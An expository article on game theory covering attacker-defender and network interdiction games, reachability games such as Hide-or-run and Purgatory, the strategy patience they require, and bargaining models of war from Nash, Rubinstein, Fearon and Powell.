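Equilibrium can disappear if only the worst-performing field counts, as it might for a defender judged by its most exposed site. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have one soldier to send to one of two sites. A site is safe unless the attacker goes there and the defender does not, and the defender's score is the *lower* of the two sites' chances of being safe. A defender that picks its site by coin toss can guarantee a score of 1/2. If the attacker picks by coin toss, the defender does best by doing the same, which gives each site a 3/4 chance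 of being safe.

But the attacker has no reason to keep tossing its coin. Spreading its attacks makes both sites slightly unsafe, whereas always attacking one makes that site much less safe, and only that site counts. The attacker's best reply is therefore always to commit to a single site, but then the defender moves there and the attacker wants to switch. The defender's guarantee of 1/2 is below the attacker's limit of 3/4, so the game has no equilibrium. Afiouni and colleagues proved that an equilibrium does exist when the defender is the only one allocating soldiers, which is common in security work.

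### Cutting the routes

In interdiction games, the players contest the routes to a place rather than the place itself. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) studies the basic game, in which an evader picks a path through a network from a start to a destination and an inspector picks one link to watch. Washburn and Wood had in mind intercepting drugs on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

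Assume first that the inspector always detects an evader who uses the watched link. A cut is a set of links such that every path from start to destination uses at least one of them, and a minimum cut is a cut with the fewest links. If a minimum cut has k links, the value of the game, defined as the probability that the inspector catches the evader, is 1/k.

The inspector can catch the evader with probability at least 1/k by choosing one of the k links in the minimum cut uniformly at random, because every path the evader can take crosses at least one of them. By Menger's theorem, a network whose minimum cut has k links also has k paths from start to destination that share no link. If the evader picks one of these paths uniformly at random, the inspector catches it with probability at most 1/k, because the watched link lies on at most one of them.

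With three separate routes, the inspector catches the evader one time in three, however many paths there are in total. If a city has thousands of ways to drive between two districts but they all use one of three bridges, the chance of capture is still 1/3. A fourth bridge could lower it to 1/4.

The minimum cut also measures how hard it is to make the destination unreachable. If k is at least 2, the inspector cannot block every path by closing a single link, so it relies on the evader not knowing which link it has chosen. An evader that knew would take a path around that link. If the inspector can watch m links at once, the same argument gives a catch probability of m/k, so the inspector must watch k links at once to be certain of a catch.

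When detection is unreliable, each link has its own probability d that an inspector watching it will detect an evader who crosses. The solution is still a minimum cut, but each link now counts as 1/d instead of 1. Suppose three separate routes have one link each, and the detection probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The links count as 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5, so the inspector catches the evader with probability 1/5. The inspector watches the reliable link one time in five and each unreliable link two times in five, because the evader prefers the routes with poor detection.

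*Network Disconnection Games* (Baïou and Barahona, 2016) reverses the roles, so that the attacker does the blocking. The attacker occupies a cut, a set of links that together block every route from start to destination, and an inspector checks one link in the hope of finding it. With perfect detection, the value of the game, which is the probability that the inspector finds the attacker, is 1/L, where L is the number of links on the shortest path. The inspector checks a random link of that path, since every cut includes at least one of them, and the attacker chooses at random among L cuts that have no link in common. The attacker is therefore harder to find when the shortest path is long, and is certain to be found when a single link connects start and destination.

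The single minimum cut is no longer enough when moving goods and inspecting links have costs. In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) let one side send goods along routes with different transport costs, while the other pays for each link it inspects and may inspect several at once. Different routes then need different probabilities of inspection, and at equilibrium the inspector may watch several links on the same path. Because each side bears its own costs, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, but Dahan and colleagues showed how to find the equilibria in polynomial time by solving a related problem of circulating goods through the network at the lowest cost.

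### What a lost option costs

Permanently closing one of three separate routes raises the evader's chance of capture from 1/3 to 1/2. In a zero-sum game, a player can never benefit from having fewer strategies. Let g(p) be the payoff that a mixed strategy p guarantees the first player. The value of the game is the largest g(p) among the mixtures that player can use. Removing some of the player's strategies doesn't change g(p) for the remaining mixtures, because the opponent has the same replies as before. The player has fewer mixtures to choose from, so the largest g(p) stays the same or falls.

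When a player loses some of its strategies, the game's value to that player stays the same if it has an optimal mixture that doesn't use them. Otherwise the value falls, sometimes by a lot. In the two-site game of the opening section, if the attacker can no longer go to B, the poorer site, its average payoff drops from 3/4 to 0, because the defender closes A every time.

This also explains why the defender in that game did worse with a gate that stays shut. The defender could no longer move its gate between rounds, while the attacker could still choose either site in each round.

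Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, ask whether an equilibrium still exists when players have limitations, such as a robot with a broken motor or a learning program that can represent only simple policies. They define a restricted equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player does as well as it can among the strategies open to it. Such an equilibrium may not exist. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if neither player can randomize, at least one of them can always do better by switching to another move.

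For one-round games, a restricted equilibrium exists if each player's set of allowed strategies is convex, which means that a player allowed to use two mixtures may also use any blend of them. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors has to play paper exactly half the time. It then does best by playing rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth, and its opponent gains 1/6 of a point per round on average. In Markov games, convexity does not guarantee that a restricted equilibrium exists. Bowling and Veloso constructed a counterexample in which each player must use the same probabilities in every state.

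Bowling and Veloso also tested a small Blotto game with two battlefields, where one army has four regiments and the other has three. The winner of a field scores one point plus one for each regiment it defeats, and the loser loses the same number. With no restrictions, the larger army's expected payoff is 14/9 points. They then let the larger army choose where to place only two of its regiments, with the other two placed at random. Its expected payoff fell to 0, which eliminated its advantage. In one equilibrium of the restricted game, the smaller army puts all three regiments on a field chosen by coin toss, and the larger army does the same with the two it controls.

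Outside zero-sum games, a player can gain by giving up options. Bowling and Veloso point to a game in which two friends want to attend a concert together but disagree about which. Each friend gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and nothing if they go separately. The game has three equilibria, and the first friend gets 2, 1 or 2/3 depending on which they play. If the first friend can only go to their own favourite and the second knows this, the second does best by going there too, so the first gets 2 for certain.

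The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The usual example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Suppose that a battle gives the defender a payoff of −2 and the attacker −1, while a retreat gives the defender −1 and the attacker 1. A defender that can retreat will do so, and the attacker, expecting this, advances. If the defender has burned the bridge, it must fight when attacked, so an attacker that knows this stays at home and the defender loses nothing. Burning the bridge helps the defender because both sides would lose from a battle, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

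## What is stable when one agent tries to keep the other from reaching a state?

Some contests have no set end, as when a smuggler looks for a way across a border while patrols move to block him, and neither side has to hurry. Game theorists model these as reachability games, which are zero-sum games played over states. One player (here the runner) tries to bring play to a target state, and the other (the blocker) tries to prevent it forever. The runner's payoff is 1 if play ever reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is its probability of reaching the target. Both players know the states and what each move does.

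### Taking turns

In the simplest reachability games the players never move at the same time. Each state belongs to one player, who picks the next state from a fixed list, and chance plays no part. Here is an example with six states and a target:

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runner | Target, 5 |
| 2 | Blocker | Target, 1 |
| 3 | Runner | 2, 5 |
| 4 | Blocker | 3, 5 |
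| 5 | Runner | 4, 6 |
| 6 | Blocker | 1, 5 |

To find the states from which the runner can force its way to the target, work backwards. Start with a set that contains only the target. Add every runner state that has at least one move into the set, and every blocker state whose moves *all* lead into the set. Repeat until nothing new joins:

1. State 1 joins, because the runner can step from there to the target.
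2. State 2 joins, because both of the blocker's moves now lead into the set.
3. State 3 joins, because the runner can step from there to state 2.
4. Nothing else joins. The blocker can leave states 4 and 6 for state 5, and from state 5 the runner can only go back to 4 or 6.

The finished set is the target's attractor. From state 3, the runner can force play to reach the target in at most three moves. From states 4, 5 and 6, the blocker can keep the runner from the target forever by always moving to state 5. A path leads from state 5 through states 6 and 1 to the target, but play follows it only if the blocker makes a mistake at state 6.

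The same split occurs in every game of this kind. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) explains that, from any state outside the attractor, the runner cannot move into it and the blocker can always stay out. Every state is therefore a certain win for one player or the other. The method is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of moves in the graph (*Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games*, 2019).

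Neither player needs to randomize or to remember how play reached the current state (a strategy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless). The runner moves to a state that joined the set earlier, and the blocker moves to a state that never joined. When chance decides some of the moves, both players still have optimal strategies that are memoryless and not randomized, although a state's value can then be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, derive this known result from a more general condition.

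Finding the optimal strategies is harder when the game involves chance. In *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, Soleymani and Farina (2026) showed how to solve turn-based games with chance in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size but far more slowly than an exponential. OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for closely related games at about the same time. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

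### Moving at the same time

The picture changes when both players choose at once. The standard example, Hide-or-run, goes back to de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*. A runner is hiding beside a road and wants to get home on the other side. Its opponent has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
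|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | They play another round | Runner gets home |
| Runner runs | Runner gets home | Runner loses |

A throw at a hidden runner wastes the snowball, which leaves the runner free to cross.

Suppose first that the runner is in a hurry. Getting home is worth 1 in the first round, γ in the second, γ² in the third and so on, with γ below 1. Let v be the value of the game at the start of a round. If the runner hides and the opponent waits, they face the same game one round later, which is worth γv now. A runner that runs with probability r therefore gets (1 − r)γv + r on average if the opponent waits, and 1 − r if it throws. At the best choice of r these are equal, and both equal v. Solving gives r = 1 − v and

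v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, the runner runs one time in eleven and the value is 10/11. With γ = 0.9999, it runs one time in 101 and the value is 100/101.

Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a value, and that both players have memoryless strategies that achieve it exactly, though they may need to randomize. One way to find the value is to guess a number for each state, solve each state as a one-round game using those guesses, and repeat with the answers as the new guesses. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single consistent set of values. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry describes Shapley's original version, which uses a chance of ending at every step instead of a discount factor.

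If the runner has unlimited time, then γ = 1 and the formula gives v = 1 and r = 0. But a runner that never runs will not get home if the opponent never throws. The runner can instead run with a small probability ε in every round. If the opponent never throws, the runner eventually gets home with probability 1. If the opponent throws in some round, the runner is hiding then with probability 1 − ε. In both cases, the runner wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

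The runner has no strategy that wins with certainty. If the runner ever runs with positive probability, the opponent can throw in the first round when this happens, which gives it some chance of a hit. If the runner never runs, the opponent can win by waiting. The value of the game is still 1, because the runner can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes.

*The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2018) restates Hugh Everett's 1957 theorem that every finite reachability game with simultaneous moves has a value, and that for every ε above 0 the runner has a memoryless strategy that guarantees the value to within ε from every state. Work from the 1970s showed that the blocker always has a memoryless strategy that achieves the value exactly. The two players differ because an endless standoff counts as a win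 for the blocker, so only the runner has to take the risk of ending it.

De Alfaro and his co-authors therefore distinguished three degrees of certainty with which a player can win. From state 3 of the graph above, the runner reaches the target in every play. In the opening section, the attacker that picks a site by coin toss, against a gate that reopens each round, gets in with probability 1, though an endless run of bad luck is possible. In Hide-or-run, the runner can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 but cannot reach it. Bordais and colleagues give a procedure for finding the states from which the runner has an optimal strategy. They also proved that a single memoryless strategy can be optimal from all of those states and within ε of optimal from the rest.

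### Purgatory

A runner in Hide-or-run that accepts a 1% risk runs once in a hundred rounds, which is easy to do. The requirement can be much harder to meet in Purgatory, a game that Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) describe in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* as a series of escape attempts. A guard hides a number between 1 and m, and a prisoner tries to guess it. After a correct guess, the prisoner moves to the next stage, where the guard hides a new number. The prisoner escapes after N correct guesses in a row. If it guesses too high, it loses for good, and if it guesses too low, it returns to the first stage. The guard also wins if the game never ends.

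With one stage and two numbers, this is the same game as Hide-or-run. Guessing 1 corresponds to hiding, and guessing 2 to running. For the guard, hiding the number 1 corresponds to throwing, and hiding the number 2 to waiting.

The value of Purgatory is 1 at every stage, however many stages and numbers there are, but getting near that value is difficult. Take two numbers and seven stages, and suppose the prisoner wants to win about nine times in ten. Let pᵢ be the probability that it guesses 2 at stage i. If the guard hides 1 at the last stage, the prisoner overshoots there with probability p₇, so p₇ can be at most about 1/10.

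Now suppose the guard hides 1 at the sixth stage and 2 at the seventh. Each time the prisoner arrives at the sixth stage, it overshoots with probability p₆ and escapes with probability close to p₇. For escapes to outnumber overshoots by about ten to one, p₆ has to be about a tenth of p₇, or 1/100. At the fifth stage the guard can hide 1 and then hide 2 twice, so p₅ has to be about a tenth of p₆ × p₇, which is 1/10,000. The exponent doubles with every step back:

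| Stage | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing 2 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻³² | 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The patience of a strategy is one divided by the smallest non-zero probability it uses. In Hide-or-run, a runner that runs with probability ε (below 1/2) has a patience of 1/ε. The prisoner in this example needs a patience of about 10⁶⁴. The exponent doubles with each added stage, so patience grows doubly exponentially. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen proved in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* that no memoryless strategy avoids this growth. In a two-number game with n stages, coming within ε of the value requires probabilities smaller than (ε²/(1 − ε)) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻². For seven stages and ε = 0.1, that is below 10⁻⁶².

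Standard algorithms struggle with such a game. One of them, strategy iteration, starts with a prisoner that guesses uniformly at random. It finds the guard's best reply and works out the prisoner's chance of escape from each stage. Then it treats each stage as a one-round game with those chances as payoffs, adopts the new mixture wherever that is an improvement, and starts again. Hansen and colleagues ran it on the seven-stage game with two numbers:

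| Iterations | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape guaranteed at the start | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.194 | 0.248 |

After a hundred million iterations, the prisoner's guarantee had reached only 0.248 in a game whose value is 1, and the computer's arithmetic was no longer precise enough to represent the strategies. A strategy that guarantees more than 0.9 needs probabilities with roughly 64 decimal digits. Computer scientists originally proposed strategy iteration as a practical alternative to a general method that takes exponential time. On simple games like this one, the general method is far faster than strategy iteration, though still too slow for practical use.

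### A blocker whose opponent is short of time

The slow progress is due to the game as well as the algorithm. A related method, value iteration, also repeatedly solves each stage as a one-round game, but it starts with the prisoner's chance of escape set to zero at every stage. After t iterations, it gives the exact value of a game in which the prisoner loses unless it escapes within t rounds. In Hide-or-run that value is t/(t + 1), so a prisoner limited to 99 rounds already escapes 99% of the time.

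After the same number of steps, strategy iteration is always at least as close to the game's true value as value iteration, so 0.248 is also an upper bound on the prisoner's chance of winning the seven-stage game within a hundred million moves. A guard that has to hold out only that long wins about three times in four, even though it loses almost surely if the game has no time limit.

If the guard hides 2 at every stage, the prisoner can never overshoot, but it escapes only by guessing 2 seven times in a row. With the cautious strategy's probabilities, given in the table above, this takes about 10¹²⁷ attempts on average. A prisoner with a deadline has to guess 2 more often, and the guard can punish this by occasionally hiding 1.

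The deadline matters even more when there are more stages. With fourteen stages and two numbers, a theorem by Hansen and colleagues implies that a prisoner with 2¹²⁸ moves escapes with probability at most about 1.6%. Making that many moves would take about 10²² years at a billion moves a second.

Their proof constructs a strategy for the guard. In the first seven stages, the guard usually hides 2, but its probability of hiding 1 rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 1/4 by the seventh stage. In the last seven, it tosses a coin to decide which number to hide. If the prisoner guesses 1 at both of the first two stages, its chance of escaping in that attempt is at most 2⁻¹⁹². If it guesses 2 at either of them, it is at least 64 times as likely to lose in that attempt as to escape.

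A blocker in this position should therefore solve the game with the deadline included. The solution of the endless game gives it no guidance. In that game the prisoner can get arbitrarily close to certain escape, so every guard strategy is optimal, even always hiding 1, which lets the prisoner out after fourteen guesses. Mertens and Neyman proved, for a much wider class of games, that the value with a deadline approaches the endless value as the deadline gets later, but in Purgatory it does so too slowly to matter.

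In games that need little patience, the endless value is a better guide. Hansen and colleagues showed that if a game has N undecided states and the runner has a strategy of patience L that comes within ε of the endless value, then k × N × Lᴺ moves are enough to come within ε + e⁻ᵏ of that value. For Hide-or-run with ε = 0.01 and k = 5, that is 500 moves.

### When the blocker needs tiny probabilities too

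In Purgatory, only the prisoner needs great patience, but Chatterjee and colleagues designed a variant, the Purgatory Duel, in which the blocker needs it too. Before each escape attempt, a fair coin decides which player is the prisoner and which is the guard. The prisoner wins the game by escaping and loses it by overshooting. If the attempts go on forever, the blocker wins, as in Purgatory.

In about half of the attempts, the blocker now has to guess numbers too. It loses if it guesses too boldly, but guessing too timidly leaves the runner every chance to escape. To play near-optimally, it has to make high guesses with doubly exponentially small probabilities, as the runner does.

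Chatterjee and colleagues found this surprising because they built the Duel by joining the starting points of a slightly simplified Purgatory and its mirror image, and in each of those games the blocker can play optimally without randomizing. The Duel differs in the range of values its states have. If every state of a reachability game has value 0 or 1, the blocker can always play optimally without randomizing. With three different values among the states, it may need exponentially small probabilities, and with more than three, doubly exponentially small ones.

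These probabilities also slowed progress on computing the value, because writing them out digit by digit takes exponential space. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) avoided this by writing each number as a short sum or difference of powers of two. A number such as 2⁻¹ − 2^(−2ⁿ) then takes little space, although it has 2ⁿ − 1 significant binary digits. They proved that every game has a short certificate for an approximate value, consisting of strategies for both players and bounds on the values. A computer can check this certificate in polynomial time, but finding it may still be hard.

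### Games without an exact equilibrium

Hide-or-run has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy guarantees the value, which here is a certain win for the runner, and no strategy guarantees that. The players can make the exploitability gap arbitrarily small but not zero, since a runner that runs with probability ε keeps it at or below ε. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) used the game to test a program that had to learn the transition probabilities, and the program settled on hiding with probability 0.999.

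The problem also arises in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose the opponent gets 1 for hitting the runner, 1/2 for an endless standoff and 0 if the runner gets home, while the runner still gets 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise. The runner can still guarantee any probability of success below 1, so in an equilibrium it would have to get home with probability 1, leaving the opponent with 0. But the opponent could do better by throwing in the first round in which the runner might run or, if the runner never runs, by waiting forever, so no equilibrium exists.

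If the standoff is worth nothing to the opponent, an exact equilibrium exists in which the runner always hides and the opponent throws at once. The opponent gets 0, but it cannot get more against a runner that stays hidden. So the other versions have no exact equilibrium because the opponent gains from mere delay.

Some kinds of game always have an exact equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite Markov game with discounting has a memoryless one, whatever the number of players. Games in which players take turns also always have an equilibrium, according to *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), but memory can greatly affect what players get. In one of the paper's examples, a player gets 1 in an equilibrium whose strategies use memory and 0 in every memoryless equilibrium.

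Simultaneous-move games also have exact equilibria if every player wants only to stay within its own set of safe states. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria of these games never require probabilities that are more than exponentially small. Adding one player that wants to reach a target can force all the players to use doubly exponentially small probabilities.

Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player undiscounted game has an approximate equilibrium that remains one over any sufficiently long horizon. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes the case of three or more players as still open. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) reports that no algorithm can decide, for every three-player game with simultaneous moves and payoffs at the end, whether the game has an exact equilibrium.

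## When do rivals do better by dividing the prize than by fighting?

The runner and the blocker in a reachability game have nothing to negotiate about, because their game is zero-sum. Rivals can both gain from a deal when fighting reduces the total they have to divide, as in the opening section's example of a defender that pays the attacker not to attack. In the two-site game, the attacker takes 0.75 on average from sites worth 4 together. If each side also loses 0.5 by fighting, the attacker expects to gain 0.25 from a fight and the defender expects to keep 4 − 0.75 − 0.5 = 2.75. Their combined total is then 3, compared with 4 if they don't fight.

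Both sides therefore prefer any payment between 0.25 and 1.25 to fighting, and these payments form the bargaining range. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a range exists under very general conditions. If side 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, both prefer peace whenever side 1 gets between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The width of this range is c₁ + c₂ whatever p is, so an imbalance of strength does not eliminate it. The stronger side demands more, but the weaker side has reason to concede more.

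### Nash's solution

A range of acceptable deals still leaves open which one the sides will reach. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), approached this by asking what properties a reasonable rule for choosing a deal should have. The rule may use only the set of feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, meaning the payoffs both sides get if bargaining fails (here 0.25 and 2.75). Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, states the properties as five axioms:

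- No other feasible deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Neither side gets less than its disagreement payoff.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a side's payoffs does not change the deal.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice.

Exactly one rule satisfies all five. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

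To see why, we can measure each side's payoff as its gain over disagreement, in units that make the product of the gains largest at (1, 1). No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery giving such a pair a small chance and (1, 1) the remaining chance would have expected gains with a product above 1. If every pair adding up to at most 2 were feasible, the two sides would be in identical positions, so the rule would have to choose (1, 1). The real set of deals is part of this larger set and still contains (1, 1), so by the last axiom the rule must choose (1, 1) there too.

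In the two-site game, a payment of x gives the attacker a gain of x − 0.25 and the defender a gain of 1.25 − x. The product of these gains is largest at x = 0.75, where each side gains 0.5. This payment equals what the attacker would take in a fight before costs, but only because the two sides' costs are equal. If a fight cost the attacker 0.1 and the defender 0.9, the payment would be 1.15.

The last axiom is the most disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of axioms to derive a rule that makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained from any acceptable deal. The two rules agree in the example so far, since either side could gain at most 1. But suppose a law caps payments at 0.75. Nash's rule still gives a payment of 0.75, because the cap removes only deals that the rule didn't select. Under Kalai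 and Smorodinsky's rule, the attacker could now gain at most 0.5 and the defender still 1, so the attacker gets a third of the total gain and a payment of about 0.58. It is a matter of judgement whether losing an option that nobody would have used should weaken a bargainer.

### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's axioms describe the agreement two bargainers reach, but not how they reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models that process. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or rejects. After a rejection, player 2 makes the next proposal, and the players keep alternating with no deadline. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by γ₁ < 1 for player 1 and by γ₂ < 1 for player 2.

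Any division of the prize can be a Nash equilibrium if each player insists on refusing less than its share, so Nash equilibrium alone doesn't predict which division the players will choose. Some of these refusals are bluffs, though, because a player offered slightly less would lose more by waiting than by accepting. Rubinstein ruled out such bluffs by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

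Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 can get y by rejecting an offer and waiting one round, which is worth γ₂y to it now. Player 1 offers exactly that much and no more, so 1 − x = γ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = γ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.8, player 1 keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, of the prize when it proposes first. It would get about 0.64 if player 2 proposed first. Player 1 gets more than half in both cases because it is more patient.

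This derivation assumes that a player asks for the same share every time it proposes. To drop the assumption, let M be the largest share player 1 gets as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. When player 2 proposes, it never needs to give up more than γ₁M, so it gets at least 1 − γ₁M. Player 1 must therefore offer it at least γ₂(1 − γ₁M), so M is at most 1 − γ₂(1 − γ₁M). Solving for M shows that it is no larger than the x above. The same argument shows that player 1's smallest equilibrium share as proposer is no smaller than x, so there is only one equilibrium, in which player 2 accepts the first offer.

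The split depends heavily on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of the pie's value. If player 1 loses even slightly less per round than player 2, player 1 gets the whole pie.

### How the two answers meet

When both players have the same discount factor γ, the formula simplifies to x = 1/(1 + γ). The first mover gets 0.526 if γ is 0.9 and 0.5025 if it is 0.99. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the players split the pie equally, which is Nash's solution for two players who get nothing if they fail to agree. If one player is more patient than the other, the limiting split maximizes a weighted version of Nash's product. If the players are as patient as in the example above, player 1's share tends to about 0.68.

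In the two-site game, the defender keeps both sites during the talks, so it loses little from delay. The danger that the talks collapse is a more natural source of pressure. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that this danger also leads to Nash's solution, according to *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025). Suppose each rejected offer carries a 10% chance of a fight. The sides then divide the surplus of 1 that a deal would save, and the proposer gets 1/1.9 of it. The attacker receives about 0.78 if it proposes first and 0.72 otherwise, and both figures approach 0.75 as the chance of collapse shrinks.

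A fight has a different effect when a side can *choose* to start it. Suppose neither side can use the sites until they agree, both are equally patient, and either can break off the talks and fight. If neither could fight, they would split the 4 equally. But the defender can get 2.75 by fighting, so it must receive at least that, which leaves the attacker with 1.25. Raising the attacker's payoff from fighting from 0.25 to 0.5 would change nothing, because the attacker already gets more than that from the deal. In Nash's solution, the same change would raise the payment to the attacker from 0.75 to 0.875. Vohra and Ray make a similar distinction for larger groups. Their solution subtracts each member's disagreement payoff from what that member receives, then multiplies the results. The threat of several members leaving together matters only if the deal would otherwise give them less than they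 could get by leaving.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Real rivals do fight, unlike the players in Rubinstein's model, who never waste anything. This may be partly because of what rivals do to each other while they are still negotiating. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) had the bargainers play a separate game in every round without a deal. If the players are patient enough, this can produce several equilibria, some with wasteful delay, even though everyone is fully informed. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers such explanations weak when both sides would prefer another equilibrium, unless something explains why they end up in the bad one.

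Fearon found two possible reasons, apart from private information, why rational states would fight when a better deal exists. One is that the prize may be indivisible. For example, only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over who would take it set off the Franco-Prussian War. Suppose a crown is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning a war over it, and a war destroys a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side. A side that gives up the crown peacefully gets 0, so it would rather fight.

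Fearon himself thought this explanation unconvincing in practice. One side can pay the other to give way, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Tossing a coin for the crown gives each side 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 from war. Powell generalized this point. Each side has some probability of winning any fight, and a lottery with the same probabilities gives both more on average because it destroys nothing.

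Once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment, because a good agreement exists but the sides cannot bind themselves to it. A regular payment is more stable than a coin toss. If the crown yields 1 a year and its holder pays the other side 0.5 every year, each side gets more than the 0.4 a year it could expect after a war. Neither then has a reason to break the arrangement, as long as the balance of strength stays the same.

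### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which he found in three situations. In the simplest, striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose a war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1, and whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to either side. No division can give both of them 0.52, so at least one will be tempted to attack. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put great weight on attacking first, he found no sign that they thought the advantage ruled out a peaceful division.

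A declining side may also attack now because its rival is growing stronger. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival can demand more, rather than a later attack. Before 1914, Austria and Germany worried about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

The third situation arises when the prize is itself a source of strength, so a concession today leads to larger demands tomorrow. Powell worked out when this makes a settlement impossible. Suppose two countries, East and West, have land that yields a total of 1 a year. East holds 0.3 of it, up to the foot of a ridge, and West holds the rest. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, the winner would take everything, and the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the land's yield. War is therefore worth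 0.4 a year to each side. East gets only 0.3 from the present border, so it will fight unless West gives up some land.

If East and West could fix the border permanently, both would prefer any line that gave East between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. But any land West gives up includes the ridge, and with the ridge East would win a war with probability 0.8. War would then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year to East, so East would not keep a promise to accept less. West would be left with at most 0.36 a year, so it fights now, while it still has the ridge and can expect 0.4 a year from war.

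For the general condition, let p be East's chance of winning now, Δ the increase that the concession brings, and d the share of the yield that war destroys. If West fights now, it gets (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it concedes, it can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). Fighting is better when

Δ > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the ridge adds 0.3, which is more than the threshold of 0.25, so no border that West would accept now would stop East from demanding more later. A border that gave East 0.7 would last once in place, but West would rather fight than agree to it. The condition ignores what West earns in the year of the concession, so it applies exactly only to very patient countries. In this example, a discount factor above about 0.88 is enough.

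A smaller jump can also lead to war, depending on who sets the terms. If the ridge raised East's chance only to 0.7, East could insist on 0.56 a year, which would leave up to 0.44 for West. A deal is possible if West can keep most of that. But if East makes all the offers and West can only accept or fight, East will leave West with only 0.24, the value to West of fighting after the jump (0.3 × 0.8). West foresees this and fights at once. Powell found that when the dissatisfied side has all the bargaining power, a sudden jump of any size leads to war if both sides are patient.

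### Slices and lumps

Rivals can avoid war when gaining land doesn't cause a sudden jump in a side's chance of winning. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a model in which this chance changes smoothly with the land a side holds. In the model, war never happens, and one side instead takes the land in slices, each too small to be worth fighting over.

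Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and one side makes all the demands. If a war would do damage c to the other side, the demanding side takes c(1 − γ)² of the land each year, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one year's yield of all the land, it takes 1% a year until the other side has nothing left. If land had no effect on strength, the demanding side would take 10% immediately and then stop. So when land adds to strength, each concession is smaller but the demands continue. They stop near an even division if extra land adds little to a side's chance of winning, but if it adds a lot, the side that starts with more land usually ends up with all of it.

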